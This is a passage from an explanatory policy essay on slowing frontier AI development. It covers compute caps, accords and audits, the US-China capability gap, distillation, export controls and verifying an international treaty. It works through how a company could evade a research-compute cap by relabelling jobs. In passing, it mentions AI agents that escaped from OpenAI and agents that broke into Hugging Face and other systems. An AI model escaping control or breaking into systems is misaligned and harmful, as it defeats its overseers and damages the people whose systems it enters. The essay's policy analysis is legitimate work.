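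In September, Amodei considered both compute limits and capability thresholds. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows them down. Lifland prefers compute limits for now. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research supports Lifland here. Computing power is easier to count, but regulators would still have to decide what each company was using it for.

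### Capping research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how such counting might work. Each company would log who ran each job on its chips, which chips the job used, how long it ran, and whether the results went into training. The company would convert the totals into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else. An independent auditor would check the share of compute in each category before the company published it.

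In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. Most of the rest goes to other research and to monitoring for misuse, or sits idle. The government would limit the share for capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more lasting system.

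A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the company has 1 million H100 equivalents and doubles that number every six months, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. A 15% cap would cut its capability research from 640,000 to 150,000. The cap limits the share and not the total, so research would grow again as the company bought chips. It would return to its old size after t months, where

150,000 × 2^(t/6) = 640,000,

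which gives t = 12.6. From then on, the company would have about as much research compute at any date as it would otherwise have had a year earlier.

Now suppose the company cheats. It uses 100,000 H100 equivalents to have existing models write and check practice problems for the next model. This is capability research, but the company reports it as serving customers. It does this by paying a contractor to order the work through its public service and send back the finished problems.

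| Case | Reported capability research | Actual capability research | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap, honest report | 150,000 | 150,000 | 12.6 months |
| 15% cap, 100,000 relabelled | 150,000 | 250,000 | 8.1 months |

The company avoids more than a third of the delay by relabelling a tenth of its computing power. It could also call the work safety research, because some of the problems test honesty.

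Larsen and Dean try to close both loopholes by counting as capability research any computing for customers whose output feeds back into training, and any safety work that also makes models more capable. An auditor who could trace each training run's data to its origin, rather than seeing only the totals, would have a good chance of finding the contractor's problems. A drawback of the strict definition is that training on human feedback, which makes models both safer and more useful, would have to share the chips allowed under the cap with projects that have no safety benefit.

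Technical checks would help more with hidden chips than with false labels. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes research into ways of proving claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference", meaning that the chips only run finished models. The contractor's job would pass that test, because a finished model can write practice problems without any training on the same chips.

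A cap would also delay any benefits of better models. The IFP mentions faster economic growth and new cures, and says nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly. Using the freed chips to serve customers would make up for some of the loss. When Larsen and Dean reduce the capability share in their example to about 20%, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, so the same chips can provide 2.7 times as much service. Demand for AI exceeded supply in 2026, so companies could probably have found buyers for at least some of the extra service. But people who need something only a better model can do, such as finding a cure, would still have to wait.

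### Who would benefit from the rules

According to Axios, Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, the term for an industry shaping the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In September he had described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want rules that would keep out new competitors.

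Others have similar suspicions but draw different conclusions. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the industry does not need to capture these regulations because it created them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time.

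The proposals differ in whom they would help:

- Mandatory evaluators would cost Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, which already has them. This supports Karpf.
- A waiting period would cost the leader most if it applied only to models that advance the highest capability reached. A company further behind could put its newest model to work at once. If Anthropic stayed ahead, it would bear most of this cost.
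- A minimum share for customers would favor established companies. A newcomer with no product could not use 70% of its chips to serve customers, and might have to rent them out instead.
- An equal cap on research compute would preserve the existing order. With the computing power they had in December 2025, a 15% cap would leave OpenAI about 261,000 H100 equivalents for capability research and Anthropic about 179,000.

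Amodei's law wouldn't apply to companies well behind the leaders, so it wouldn't burden most start-ups. It could still stop a newcomer from catching up, because the newcomer would need permission just as it became a serious rival.

Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% either the day the outline appeared or the next morning, which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. This is weak evidence, since they may have been responding to something else. More importantly, a rule that helps Anthropic could also reduce the danger. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to have someone else write the details, but they aren't evidence of whether the rule would work.

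### The White House Accord

The US government chose a much lighter approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether the models hack other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should oversee this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

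The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which would give developers more computing power for training.

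Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It includes no penalties and no limit on speed, so each developer still has as much to gain by going faster. Audits might make developers do more safety research, but in Gan's model this helps less than one might expect:

| Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing developers, 5% of compute for safety | 50% | 75% |
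| Racing developers, 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule on speed, 25% for safety | Not reported | 4% |

More safety research lets each developer race faster, and in the second row they use all their remaining computing power to do so. If audits instead made the same amount of safety research more productive, developers would speed up and undo 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Passing the four layers into law would make them compulsory but still let each company choose its speed. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

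The percentages depend on the same illustrative assumptions as the rest of Gan's model, which also leaves out the audits. An auditor who found a serious fault could delay an AI model while the company fixed it. OpenAI's halt that summer began this way, with a security failure rather than a limit on speed. The accord might therefore slow development a little as a side effect, but the length of any delay would depend on what the auditors found and whether the company acted on it.

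## The objection that China would overtake

The limits on speed proposed in the United States would not bind Chinese developers. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as quoted by Axios, gave this as a reason not to slow down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead in AI.

To rule out any slowdown, this argument needs four premises:

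1. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones during a slowdown.
2. They could keep improving without new American models to learn from.
3. They would not slow down too.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates of China's lag from 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, largely because they measure different things. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI. Some rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is still relevant to China because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

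| Date | Models compared | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American | CAISI's set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | ECI | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and best closed | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
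| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and best closed | Hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI put the average gap in scores over the same period at 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Other measures show almost no gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had closed "almost completely". Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. But a gap of a few percent can still amount to months of progress, since 3% of an ECI score of 160 is about 5 points, or four months.

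Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, made China look even closer. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 trailed only those two models on Artificial Analysis's index. It ranked ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about 12 weeks earlier.

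The same model did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 still completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could be dangerous despite the lag, although the network had no active defenders.

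Chinese developers seem to be about half a year behind American developers overall, and perhaps three months behind in their strongest areas. American developers typically match each other's records within 13 weeks, so their closest competitors are mostly one another. The gaps between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

### The DeepSeek shock

Opinion about the gap has changed more sharply than the gap itself. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. R1 came out about six weeks after OpenAI's o1 and scored roughly 3 points lower on the ECI.

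The small amount of compute used to train R1 was as surprising as its quality. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of what GPT-4 took. xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 for Grok 3, which came out a month later and scored about the same. R1's training in written reasoning is probably part of the reason it needed so much less. The fall in share prices suggests that many investors had expected only companies with budgets as large as those of American developers to build such models.

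The alarm faded, and a later US government test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found DeepSeek behind American developers in performance, cost and security. American policymakers were reassured by a Chinese lag of 6 to 12 months until Kimi K3 alarmed them again. Gul thinks they should worry less about any one company, because China has dozens of strong developers and the leader among them keeps changing.

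### Whether China could keep going alone

If Chinese developers make progress partly by learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too. The most direct way to learn is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch, but it requires a stronger model to copy.

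In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. In its report, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

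Kimi K3's uneven results are some evidence of dependence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the model's weakness at hacking fits the accusations. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill. Chinese developers also kept up when American progress more than doubled in speed after the first reasoning models, which is easier to explain if they were learning from the leaders.

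DeepSeek-R1, however, shows that Chinese researchers can do more than imitate. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, yet R1 appeared within weeks.

A simple model shows how much the answer matters. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and would manage a share a of their present speed alone. The rest comes from following American models, and it shrinks in proportion as the gap closes. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese ones would draw level after

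7 × ln(1/a) / (1 − a) months.

| Speed China could manage alone | If American developers stop | If they slow to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the present speed | Level after 7 months | Level after 28 months |
| 50% | Level after 10 months | Lead settles at 3.5 months |
| 25% | Level after 13 months | Lead settles at 4.7 months |

Even heavy dependence would not protect the American lead during a long halt, because Chinese developers would eventually pass the last American model on their own. In a partial slowdown, however, American developers could keep the lead indefinitely by moving faster than China could alone, assuming that neither side's AI starts to speed up its own development. Nobody has measured how fast China could go alone.

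Withholding new models from the public would cut off this help sooner than training them more slowly would, because rivals can't distill a model they can't use.

### Chips and export controls

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A developer with fewer chips has to do smaller training runs, try fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, and this disadvantage grows as leading models need more computing power.

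China has so far trailed further in chips than in models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-5, released three months earlier, used roughly 16 times as much, although that figure is speculative. If methods become three times as efficient each year, it should take about two and a half years to make up a sixteenfold shortage through better methods alone. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored only slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was released less than seven months earlier.

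Distillation may be part of the explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that it could undercut the chip controls, because Chinese developers can draw on abilities that American companies paid to create. Restricting both chips and distillation might therefore do more than restricting either alone. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

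Effective controls would make an American slowdown safer, since Chinese developers could not use the time to train far larger models. They might matter even more once AI does most AI research, because that research needs a lot of computing power for experiments. But they also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow down is another attempt to hold China back.

### How China responded to the calls for pacing

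In the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world. China's first response to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar news feature, reports that Beijing dismissed them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

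The tone changed within two weeks. American and Chinese economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. On September 28 China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

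The channel doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI broke into Chinese government systems, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them.

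Bessent, who had said that China wouldn't pause, was planning further talks by November. He said at a dinner in New York that the United States would discuss AI with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and hoped to build a channel for risk warnings and compare ways of testing large models (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026)). On November 24, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. It suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

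None of this shows that China would slow down, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a joint limit either, because the United States has not publicly offered one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). A Chinese official could make Bessent's argument in reverse, citing Trump as proof that the Americans won't pause. In an assurance game, each side would slow down if the other did, but beliefs like these can keep both racing.

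### The dangers of the race itself

Supporters of racing usually compare a world led by the United States with one led by China. Rendall and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out two other possible outcomes, war and the loss of human control over AI.

Their case about war depends on uncertainty. Nobody can reliably count or measure AI the way satellites can count missiles and aircraft, so two states could each believe they would win a conflict. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon find its submarines or build a perfect missile defense, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But a mistaken fear could still make a government quick to strike in a crisis, especially if automation left it only minutes to decide.

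Loss of control would hurt both countries, and a close race gives each government a reason to skip safety checks, much as it does for the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Whether racing is worth these risks depends on how bad each result would be. With the payoffs used earlier for two racing developers (10 for winning, −10 for losing to the rival and −90 for a disaster), losing is 20 worse than winning and a disaster is 100 worse. To be worthwhile, racing would have to reduce the chance of losing by at least five percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of disaster. For someone who thought a Chinese lead would be as bad as a disaster, a reduction of one point would be enough.

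There are serious reasons to fear a Chinese lead, apart from what an authoritarian government might do with the technology. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. A developer can't recall a model once people have copies. On the other hand, an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

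### Three policies

Trump and Bessent's policy is not to slow down at all. This makes most sense if the American lead is tiny, China could continue alone, and the danger from AI is low. It is harder to defend with a lead of about seven months, because a two-month delay would leave American developers ahead even if China continued at full speed.

A second policy is to slow down by no more than the lead. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model would cause a delay of about two to five months, which would fit within a seven-month lead. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on research computing, with an estimated delay of one year, would exceed that lead unless Chinese progress also slowed. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would also exceed it.

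Lifland expects the necessary safety work to take many years, so he prefers an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, called Plan A. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. Developers make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they advance together under shared limits. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. They present Plan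 A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and want something like it soon.

One reader of the post objected that Plan A assumes politicians will come to see AI and China as a single problem. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. American companies would also have to give up their secrets and lead, which their investors would fiercely resist.

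The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could still use existing AI. MIRI intends the halt to last until development can continue safely, but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

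Pausing before an agreement exists would put negotiators under time pressure. Under the simple model above, China would catch up in 7 to 13 months if American developers stopped completely. The two governments allowed about two months between agreeing to the AI dialogue and its next round, and that round was only for exchanging views.

### How each side could check the other

Neither government would trust the other's word, so an agreement would need inspections. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then check what each data centre was doing with them. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could trace new ones from the factory. At declared data centres, inspectors could examine logs or rerun a randomly chosen part of a computation to see whether the results matched. Undeclared sites would be the hardest to deal with, and governments would have to rely on satellites, spies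 and whistleblowers to find them.

Inspectors would be looking for hidden sites with enough chips to train a large model. An H100 chip does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them could complete roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is over half the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records. A site that size would be as big as xAI's first Colossus, and its power use would make it hard to hide. But a site with 10,000 chips, less than a thousandth of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could exceed GPT-4's training compute in the same time.

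The task would also get harder each year. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient annually, then after two years a cheater would need only 11,000 chips to do what once took 100,000. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant partly to prevent this, but a few researchers with laptops are much harder to find than a data centre. Plan A would instead require every developer to publish its work, so that foreign experts can see what each one is doing and no country gains a private advantage from a new method. However, a secret project could also use the published research to reduce the number of hidden chips it needs.

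*AI 2040* therefore adds a threat to the inspections, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As in nuclear deterrence, each side could attack the other, in this case by targeting its data centres. That could discourage cheating, but a false alarm about a hidden project might start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.
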